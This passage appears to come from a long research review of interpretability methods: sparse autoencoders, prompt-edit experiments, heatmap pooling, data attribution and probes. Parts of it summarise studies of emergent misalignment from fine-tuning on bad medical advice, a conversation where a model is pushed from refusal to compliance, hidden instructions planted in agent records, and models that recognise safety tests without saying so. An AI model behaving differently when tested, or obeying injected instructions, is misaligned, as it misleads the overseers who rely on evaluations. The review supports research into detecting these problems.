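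Most features were fast, and a small group were slow. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions on different subjects and trained probes to predict the current subject. Probes on the slowest features did almost as well as probes on features selected using the subject labels. But slow features were harder to describe. A language model wrote explanations of Gemma's features and used them to predict where the features would be active. Its predictions scored 0.79 on average for the slowest 1% of features and 0.89 for the fastest half.

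In another test, Gemma read records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. Luo and colleagues trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Probes on the slow features' memories kept more of their accuracy than probes on standard SAE features or on the model's activations. This comparison gives the Persistent SAE an advantage, because the memory belongs to the SAE and would retain a trace of the instructions even if the language model had lost it. Adding the slow features' directions to Gemma's activations had the largest and most consistent effect on whether Gemma reported malicious instructions, which is better evidence that these features matter to the model.

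### Averaging over a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, change the input and leave the loss alone. They take all the tokens $T$ in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and average their activations:

$$\bar x=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t,\qquad \mathcal L=\|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}\|^2$$

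An average has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the SAE itself doesn't need to change. Averaging acts as a low-pass filter because variation between tokens largely cancels. In the earlier example, the formal vector made up 1% of each activation's squared length. If the rest varied independently around zero, averaging 200 tokens would shrink its squared length from 0.99 to about 0.005, and the formal vector would make up two thirds of the new total. The gain would be smaller in practice because the activations in a turn also share components for topic and language.

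Der and colleagues trained the SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using about 1.58 million assistant turns from a public collection of chats. It has 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active per turn. On averages from new turns, its squared error was 0.097 times the average's squared length, compared with 0.355 for a per-token SAE of the same size. Much of this gap comes from unfamiliar input, since the per-token SAE was never trained on averages. The turn-averaged SAE did even worse on single tokens, with an error of 1.799, compared with 1 for an output of all zeros. A fairer comparison would average the per-token SAE's reconstructions over the turn.

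A nested version handles both kinds of input. Its loss is

$$\sum_t\|x_t-\hat x_t\|^2+\alpha\,\|\bar x-\hat{\bar x}_{\text{inner}}\|^2$$

where the second reconstruction may use only the first half of the features. With $\alpha=1$, the error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens, where the per-token SAE scored 0.162. The two aims hardly conflict.

In one example, an assistant answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this type and one for false numerical statements made with confidence. The per-token list had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error. Being wrong is a property of the whole sentence, much like word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, so a per-token list might miss it. But the model may get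 most such puzzles wrong, in which case a feature for the type of puzzle would be described the same way. Checking whether the feature is also active on correct answers to the same puzzles would distinguish the two.

For a broader test, Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's Claude language models, summarized 2,000 turns in 24 fields, including topic, tone and certainty. To measure coverage, the same model compared two lists of feature descriptions with each summary and chose the more complete list. To measure discrimination, it tried to pick which of ten texts a single list described. The per-token and nested lists ranked features by either the sum or the maximum of their strengths over the turn.

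| | Right text out of ten | Coverage, share of comparisons won | Coverage, average rank of five | Similarity of descriptions to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

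Turn-averaged features gave the most complete descriptions, but per-token features were better at identifying the text. An unusual word is good evidence of which text it came from, and averaging weakens that evidence. A single trigger word in a 200-token turn gets only 1/200 of the weight in the average, so someone relying on turn-averaged features could miss a cue that a per-token list would show.

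The 87.9% figure is an average over four opponents, one of which almost never won. Against the per-token list ranked by maximum, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of comparisons. The result also depends on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's reply, a common way to control its format, the average fell to 49.1%, about chance. With a smaller Claude model as the judge, the average was 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. The last column of the table uses a numerical comparison between descriptions and summaries instead of a judge, and its differences are small.

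A language model also wrote the feature descriptions, with different instructions for the two kinds of feature. For turn-averaged features it read whole turns with one strength each, while for per-token features it saw strengths marked on individual tokens. The first procedure predictably led to more descriptions of whole turns, so some of the advantage in coverage may come from how the features were described.

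The nested SAE's results are also puzzling. About 99% of the features in its summed list came from the half trained on averages, yet Sonnet preferred the per-token lists. If learning from averages were enough for good coverage, the summed list should have done better. However, Der and colleagues compiled the nested SAE's lists by applying it to single tokens, which may have made its turn-level features perform worse than they could.

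### Attribution graphs with one node per turn

Features for whole turns also make attribution graphs smaller. Suppose a conversation has 10 turns and 250 tokens, and 128 features are active at a time in each of four layers. The graph has about 128,000 possible nodes if each node covers one token, but only about 5,000 if each covers a turn.

The arrow from feature $A$ to feature $B$ in a later layer has the weight

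$$W_{A\to B}=\frac1{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A}\alpha_{A,t}\,(d_A\cdot g_t)$$

Here $T_A$ is the turn in which $A$ is active, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is $A$'s strength at token $t$, and $d_A$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ would affect $B$'s input, averaged over $B$'s turn. The weight estimates $A$'s average contribution per token. For a turn-averaged feature, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same at every token.

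Der and colleagues applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million arrows. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 arrows, and they assembled a readable part of that by hand. They traced the strongest arrows back from a feature for repetitive output to one for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and standard AI disclaimers in earlier turns. The same procedure on the graph built from per-token features led to chemical names and the data format JSON.

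The first explanation is easier to believe, but it may not be more accurate. To test the arrows, the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations throughout its turn and measured the change in the target feature. Over 300 other conversations, the weights predicted the direction of the change almost perfectly for all three kinds of SAE. They predicted its size less well for turn-averaged features than for the others. Turn-averaged features also left more of the model's computation unexplained. The nested SAE left the least unexplained, which makes it a promising compromise.

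Another experiment paired a twelve-paragraph system prompt (standing instructions to the model) with eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution always rose, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and by similar amounts for every kind of SAE. None of the questions targeted the only paragraph about register, which told the model to use a formal, academic tone.

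### Features active on many tokens

Formality is present to some degree in every text, so a feature for it might be active on a large share of all tokens. SAEs do learn features that are active this often. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the two most common features in GPT-2 tracked position in the text and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. It also describes pairs of common features with opposite directions, and suggests that these pairs are a sign of failed optimization.

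In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that these features reflect the language model. They call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the part of a late layer's activations in Gemma-2-2B that an SAE's dense features could represent, then trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the part that an equal number of ordinary features could represent, the new SAE still learned dense ones. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, which would explain the opposite pairs.

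Formality could well be such a quantity, but Sun and colleagues did not find a pair for it. Their categories of dense features include position in a sentence or paragraph, the first letter of the next word, whether the current word carries much meaning, and how uncertain the model is about the next token. They explain fewer than half of the dense features, so some of the others may concern register.

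People might also overlook a property of a passage because one category of dense features, which stay active over long stretches of text, changes meaning from one text to another. In one passage, a pair of opposite features seemed to separate facts about a casino from its search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one side of a pair and let it continue the text. A second language model then compared the continuation with passages where each feature had been active. For the eleven best pairs, the second model could not tell which feature the continuation matched in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Someone who tried to name such a feature by comparing its strongest examples across many texts would find nothing in common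 among them.

Some researchers suppress dense features by adding a penalty to the loss, and others filter out the most common features when they compile a list. Both practices remove a lot of clutter, but they could also remove the features best suited to representing register before anyone examines them.

### Absent from the features or from the list

Per-token features can represent style. In another of Der and colleagues' examples, an assistant compared a neuron's activity to a firework show. The per-token list included features for metaphor, poetic writing and casual, energetic speech, and missed only the combination of enthusiasm with technical explanation. Der and colleagues selected all these examples by hand to illustrate the contrast between the methods, so the per-token features may do better on typical turns.

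Sparse autoencoders do much better when their features are ranked differently. Der and colleagues had Qwen answer questions under instructions that either encouraged or suppressed a trait, such as flattery, and used existing responses of this kind for 240 other traits. They ranked features by the ratio of their average strengths in the two sets of responses, leaving out features with a density above 20%. For a theatrical manner, the top per-token feature was for archaic, flowery language, with a ratio of 441, and the top turn-averaged feature was similar, with a ratio of 398. For conciseness, the top per-token feature was for compressed summaries, while the top turn-averaged feature was for a mixture of refusals and harmful content. The researchers did not measure which SAE was better overall, but the per-token SAE clearly had features for many of these styles.

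Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with an existing per-token SAE for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They recorded which features were active anywhere in each document and looked for those whose frequency differed most between two sets of documents. One test compared a model's answers to the same questions in different tones. A language model scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the known difference in tone, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise, and the average was 0.8. Some matches were indirect. For example, the feature for an "organized" tone concerned transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

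Jiang and colleagues used only the maximum strength of each feature. Der and colleagues had found this measure unreliable for high-level properties, but they looked at single turns, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared documents. A feature for formal language may be the one that best separates formal texts from casual ones even if it is far from the strongest in any formal text, so a list of the strongest features in one prompt would miss it.

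These results suggest that the features represent many styles, which are then lost when people rank the features. They don't rule out that the features miss other styles, because the tests mostly involved conspicuous styles that already have names. Ranking features by contrast also requires knowing what to compare. Someone who suspects flattery can write the two sets of instructions, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may not know which texts to use.

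Correlations within a single data set can sometimes supply the contrast. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts, including conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone, among 990 others. They searched for pairs of features that often occurred together but had unrelated descriptions, and recovered the planted combinations. A language model given the texts directly found these combinations only some of the time.

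Even then, finding a feature in a text doesn't show that a model responds to it. Jiang and colleagues used their SAE to analyze texts that other models had written or been trained on, so its features describe those texts, not the other models' computations. To find out what a model had learned, they had to change its input. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, their method linked mathematical notation and lists in the prompt with a feature for "hope" in the response. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", at the end of many solutions. They then wrote new prompts that varied in several such properties. Tulu-3 tended to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the task was to write code.

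## Editing whole inputs and pooling attributions

Jiang and colleagues studied Tulu-3 by changing its input. This approach requires no heatmap or list of features, so it suits diffuse cues as well as localized ones. Another approach pools attributions over many inputs, which may reveal a pattern too faint to notice in any single explanation.

### Automated experiments on prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate the search for revealing edits. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in a language model and then for whatever in the prompt causes it. It first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question about a single response, so that every later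 measurement uses the same definition of the behavior. An agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how the rate changes. It runs 10 to 15 such experiments per behavior, testing rival explanations as well as the most likely one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The whole investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, to explain a 50-line animation script. One function multiplied a random fraction by a number called "max", rounded down and added a number called "min". With "max" at 10 and "min" at 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered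 the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma seems to have relied on names that suggest a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

Those names are a localized cue, and an attribution method might well have marked them. But an agent could use the same procedure to rewrite a whole prompt in casual language. Such a rewrite changes many words, and any one of them could be responsible for the result. One of CHIVE's checks would help, in which a second agent redoes each edit from a description of its intent. About 90% of Karvonen and colleagues' cases passed this check. If several independent casual versions of a prompt all changed the behavior, and several formal paraphrases did not, register would be a much better explanation than any particular word.

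Thirty responses are plenty to detect a drop from 87% to 3%, but a change of register might shift a behavior's rate by only five percentage points. If the rate is near 50%, it takes about 800 responses to each version for a shift that small to reach two standard errors. It is usually better to spread these responses over many prompts, because a model that responds to register should do so in more than one conversation.

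A person or an agent also has to think of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues expect strong models to do this easily. They took four behaviors whose causes other researchers had found with an interpretability tool, and asked two older Claude models to guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. For each behavior, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But none of the four causes was a style or register, so this is weak evidence about how readily a model would guess one.

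For images, a counterfactual explainer can search for the edit automatically. It looks for a small, realistic change that makes the network change its answer, and a person then judges whether the true class changed too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a correction method based on such edits. In one data set, the task was to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, but the lightness of the background matched the answer in 98% of the training images. On test images with an uninformative background, the network's accuracy was only 51.1%. The method took the edits that changed the network's answer but not the true class, added them to the training data with their original labels, and retrained the network's last layer. This raised accuracy to 94.5%. Nobody had to identify the background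 as the cue, although a second network, trained on balanced data, replaced the human judge. The method was less successful with color casts in tissue images from two hospitals, raising accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% in one version of the data and leaving it at 75.4% in another.

### Tools that read activations

Because CHIVE measures the effect of every edit, Karvonen and colleagues could test whether interpretability tools help predict those effects. They gave a predictor language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The true cases were edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and the false cases were edits that had changed it by at most 15.

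The predictor could consult one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of a single activation. The third was an SAE tool, which listed the 15 strongest features at each token the predictor chose. The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 cases from Gemma.

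| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini perform considerably worse. The tools also did not help Opus on cases from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, or when Karvonen and colleagues allowed more calls or more tokens per call.

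The autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions for 479 edits that changed the behavior, and found a statement that the concept caused the behavior in only three cases. Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behavior and 30% of those that did not. But most of this information was already apparent from the conversation, and adding the hints to the prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

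The descriptions could also be misleading. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video platform Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", the default value for an unrelated tool in the same prompt. Because xqc is a famous streamer, many of the autoencoder's descriptions at that token were about famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default value was irrelevant, although changing it eliminated the behavior.

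An activation records the model's state during one run on one prompt. Even a perfect description of it may not show what the model would have written given a different prompt, and probes have the same limitation.

The tools failed even when the cue had a clear position, since many of the causes that Karvonen and colleagues describe are localized, such as a parameter name, a default value or one line of the instructions. The selection of cases also made diffuse cues less likely to appear. One filter removed explanations that amounted to a vague statistical association, such as a story's character getting a certain name when several elements are present together. Another removed edits that changed more than one thing. A rewrite in a different register could easily fail both filters. The tools were no more useful on the unfiltered cases, but few of those may have involved such rewrites.

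The SAE might have done better with a comparison between sets of texts, but Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor only the strongest features at tokens of one conversation. They also did not let it change any activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment. Tools like these have helped audit behaviors that researchers planted by fine-tuning, where the planted concept often appears in the activations but not in the prompt.

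Training worked better than tools. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of such cases about itself, its AUROC on new cases came within 0.03 of Opus's. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did equally well, so Qwen probably learned regularities in its own behavior and gained nothing from access to its internal states.

### Clustering and averaging heatmaps

Researchers were pooling explanations of image classifiers well before these experiments. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class by layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and measures how similar each pair is. For heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, a common measure is

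$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as points joined by links of these strengths and divides them where the links are weak. The user then has a few clusters to inspect instead of thousands of heatmaps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier that recognized horses. It grouped the heatmaps into four clusters. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Adding the tag to a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse". SpRAy also exposed a cue that the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. A neural network recognized airplanes partly by the padding added to make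 each picture square, which was mostly plain blue for airplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. This cue was more diffuse than the tag because it ran along the image's borders and contained no object.

The tag produced two clusters because it was in different places in portrait and landscape images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) criticizes SpRAy for this dependence on position, which can split a single cue into what look like several strategies.

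For some diffuse cues, averaging attributions by position removes the little evidence that individual heatmaps contain. In the earlier example of a network that measures the energy at one frequency, the heatmap of a pure wave had stripes. Shifting the wave by a phase $\varphi$ changes the score of pixel $i$ to $\frac1n\big(1+\cos(2\theta_i+2\varphi)\big)$. Over many images with random phases, the cosine averages to zero and every pixel's average score is $1/n$, so the pooled heatmap is uniform. Pooling scores for frequencies instead of pixels would avoid this.

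Hinns and Martens pool attributions by meaning, using a segmentation model to find named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "watermark". Their method averages the heatmap over each part, ranks the parts and combines the results for many images. They tested it by putting a watermark in a random corner of some training pictures of zebras and none of the horses. The watermark stood out clearly in the pooled results once at least 15% of the zebra training pictures had it. Accuracy was a much less sensitive sign, differing by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without the watermark even when a quarter of the zebra training pictures had it. The heatmaps for all the networks came from the same watermarked test pictures, so the watermark's visibility alone cannot account for its rise in rank.

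The method can also pick up large regions. In a data set where climbing usually takes place on rock walls, a network trained on more varied pictures gave less importance to the rock and more to the climber. But the segmentation model needs a name and an outline for each part, so the method cannot capture the lightness or color cast of a whole picture.

Delzer and Bender avoided this problem with a version of SpRAy that clusters attributions to a deeper layer instead of to pixels. A color cast overlaps with everything else in the picture, but a deeper layer may represent it separately. They tried to sort images by cue in nine data sets, most with only 800 training images. The clusters were good enough to do this in five: both versions of the background-lightness data, a set in which the cue was the size of an ovarian follicle, one of two versions with a watermark, and one of two with a color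 cast. SpRAy failed on the other watermark and color-cast versions and on both sets in which the cue was a person's sex. Whether a cue was localized or diffuse therefore did not determine whether the method worked. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have repeated them.

### Tracing outputs to training data

A network may respond to the absence of a cue, which no heatmap of the input can highlight. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The most influential training pictures all showed sheep with the square, and heatmaps of those pictures highlighted the square.

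A style may owe a little to each of many training passages. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, looked for such influence in small language models. To trace a generated text, they made two copies of the model, trained one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely, and calculated the influence of each training passage $x$ as

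$$\big|\ell(x,\theta_-)-\ell(x,\theta_+)\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights of the two copies. As a check, they trained the original model for one step on the most influential passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the probability changed by 134% after training on the top passage and by 77% after training on the top 20. For a model trained on books by many authors, the corresponding changes were 98% and 471%.

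Berdoz and colleagues conclude that stylistic influence is typically spread over many passages. Their comparison suggests this but doesn't isolate style, because the books also differ in subject. For example, the top-ranked passage for a generated battle scene was a battle scene from the same book as the prompt. The two models also differed in stability. Training on 20 random passages changed the probability by 43% for the model trained on books and by 9% for the one trained on Wikipedia.

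### A register of unwarranted certainty

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) asked which training tokens are responsible. They note that harmful content alone does not explain the effect, because presenting the same insecure code as educational material largely prevented it.

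Their data consisted of 6,849 medical questions with fluent but incorrect answers, and they started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on this material. For token $y_i$ of an answer to question $x$, the score is

$$s_i=\log p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning made to them. A high score means that fine-tuning made the token much more likely in that position.

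The top 5% of tokens held 32% of the total positive score. They would hold a similar share, about 33%, if half of the tokens had positive scores and these followed an exponential distribution. Which tokens ranked highest is more informative. An average answer has 60 tokens, so only about three would be in the top 5%, and a reader of one answer might see "completely" or "safe" marked without noticing a pattern. Over thousands of answers, however, the top-ranked words tended to do one of three things. They reassured the reader ("perfectly", "fine"), played down risks ("minimal", "unnecessary") or generalized ("usually", "any").

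Masud and Parvez describe this as a register of unwarranted certainty and measure it with a list of about 90 words. In Llama, these words made up 5.3% of tokens but received 12.9% of the score within the top 1%. Medical terms made up 2.9% of tokens but received only 0.44% of that score. The list is crude because it includes words such as "not", "can" and "should", which are also common in sound advice.

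Rare words could also have produced the pattern, because fine-tuning has more room to raise the probability of a word that the original model considered unlikely. The correlation between a token's score and how surprising it was to the original model was 0.68. Masud and Parvez therefore divided the tokens into five groups by surprise and calculated, for each group $q$,

$$E(q)=\frac{P(\text{register}\mid\text{top }1\%,\,q)}{P(\text{register}\mid q)}$$

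A value above 1 means that register words are overrepresented among the top tokens compared with equally surprising tokens. In Llama, all five values were above 1, with a median of 1.86. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 1.10, and it fell to 0.77 after a further correction for differences between whole answers. The register finding therefore holds only for Llama. In Qwen, the rarity of the words explains most of the overrepresentation.

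To test whether the high-scoring tokens matter, Masud and Parvez fine-tuned new, smaller models on the same answers and masked some tokens from the loss. The text stayed complete, but the models were not trained to predict the masked tokens. Each model then answered eight non-medical questions 100 times. The table shows the share of these responses that GPT-4o judged coherent but misaligned.

| Tokens removed from the loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
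|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The effect is large in both models, but it is better evidence about high-scoring tokens in general than about register. Register words make up 5.3% of tokens, so they can account for at most about 13% of a mask that covers 40%. The mask also removed the tokens the model had the most to learn from. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 12.5 on new examples of the bad advice with the mask, compared with 6.3 after normal fine-tuning. The model may have remained harmless partly because it learned less overall.

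One result counts against that explanation. Masking the top tokens rather than random ones multiplied the Llama model's perplexity by 3.7 on register words but by only 1.3 on medical terms, so the model still learned most of the medical vocabulary. A direct test would mask only the register words, or rewrite the same bad advice in a hesitant tone. The experiment also used very small models, one training run per condition and a single judge. With only eight questions, the 95% interval for the 8.6% figure runs from 3.0% to 14.9%.

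### Style and format as training signals

Other experiments support the idea that misalignment can come from how training data is expressed. Masud and Parvez cite a study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning to reward harmless stylistic traits, such as poor rhetorical appeals, and produced broad misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences also led to misalignment, in 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%). However, a taste in music or art is content rather than style, so this result shows only that the data need not be harmful.

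In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of whole data sets but kept the content the same. For example, they turned a question about blood donation into a request to complete a computer function. Such changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and they report that data in the form of advice had a stronger effect than the same content as code. In the medical data, the confident wording of the advice probably disappeared with the format. But in their example from a data set of odd aesthetic preferences, the function returned the original sentence word for word, so a change of register is less likely to explain the reduction there.

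Format also affected the models' activations. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues calculated a direction associated with misalignment. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from medical advice and aesthetic preferences, which share a conversational format, had a cosine similarity of 0.80, while those from medical advice and the same advice written as code had a similarity of only 0.46. A direction from one data set can therefore be unreliable for a model trained on another. Removing the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

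Pooling the training prompts also helped predict which questions would bring out the misalignment. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness at the best layer. An average over many prompts preserves what they have in common, which includes their format but also other properties. For three of the four data sets, the closest test prompts were also the most open-ended.

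In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share the training data's task than to prompts that share its subject. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice might therefore give worse answers when asked for financial advice than when asked to summarize a medical article.

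## Probes for evaluation awareness and the format of the prompt

A probe can detect a diffuse cue that no heatmap could mark, but it can also miss one, as concept vectors missed the planted blur. Less obviously, a probe can respond to a different cue from the one it is named for. Li and colleagues' directions for misalignment suggested this problem, because they depended partly on the format of the training data. The clearest evidence comes from probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use.

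Developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave once people use it, but the results are a poor guide if the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it. A common check is to look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, yet it spontaneously mentioned a test only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, so researchers have turned to activations.

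### The first probes

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the best model in that study had an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The transcripts therefore contained usable cues, but the score doesn't show which ones. Asking a model whether it is in a test may also put the idea into the prompt.

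Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided asking by building probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The one that generalized best came from short exchanges in which the same question about being in a test received opposite answers. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gave a direction $d$. The score of a new prompt with $T$ tokens is

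$$s(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\cdot d$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Averaging over all tokens makes the probe well suited to diffuse cues.

On a standard set of test questions and real requests from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had captured evaluation awareness and not a spurious correlation. The probe also flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests. But some of the real requests it misclassified were math problems that looked like benchmark questions.

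Length and special characters are weak baselines. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on the same SAD data using only the words in each prompt, without their order, and it scored 0.993. Words such as "choices" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" were among those that predicted real use. This classifier learned from the labels, so its score is not directly comparable with the probe's. But the result means that a probe could score high on this data just as easily by detecting multiple-choice questions as by detecting tests.

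### Crossing context with format

Devbunova separated the two possibilities with a two-by-two design that varied context (whether a prompt came from a test or from real use) and format.

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | Users' requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

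The first probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token. Devbunova trained it in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The benchmark questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the requests. To stop the probe from using length, Devbunova divided the prompts into 30 length ranges and took equal numbers of benchmark questions and requests from each, which left 1,076 prompts per class.

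Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. At first, some rewrites contained answers, and the probe flagged 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%. The table shows the share of each group that the probe flagged at one layer, and the results of a second probe trained on all four groups.

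| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Real requests | Real requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the real requests in an impersonal, academic tone without changing their structure. The first probe flagged about 0% of these. It flagged 88% to 91% of the rewrites that had both an academic tone and a benchmark format, slightly fewer than with the format alone. The cue was therefore layout, not register, though register would have been a reasonable guess because benchmark questions also tend to be more formal than chats.

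This result covers only one probe and doesn't show that Llama ignores register. Layout separated the training classes almost perfectly, so giving weight to tone would have improved the probe's accuracy very little. If both classes had shared a layout and differed in tone, the same procedure might have produced a register detector that was still labelled "evaluation awareness". The share could also be 0% even if scores shifted, as long as they didn't cross the threshold.

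The 94.5% are errors if the labels record where a prompt came from. But a person who saw a user's request rewritten as a question with four options would reasonably take it for a test, and a model might too. In that case, the probe could be correctly detecting how the model treats the prompt.

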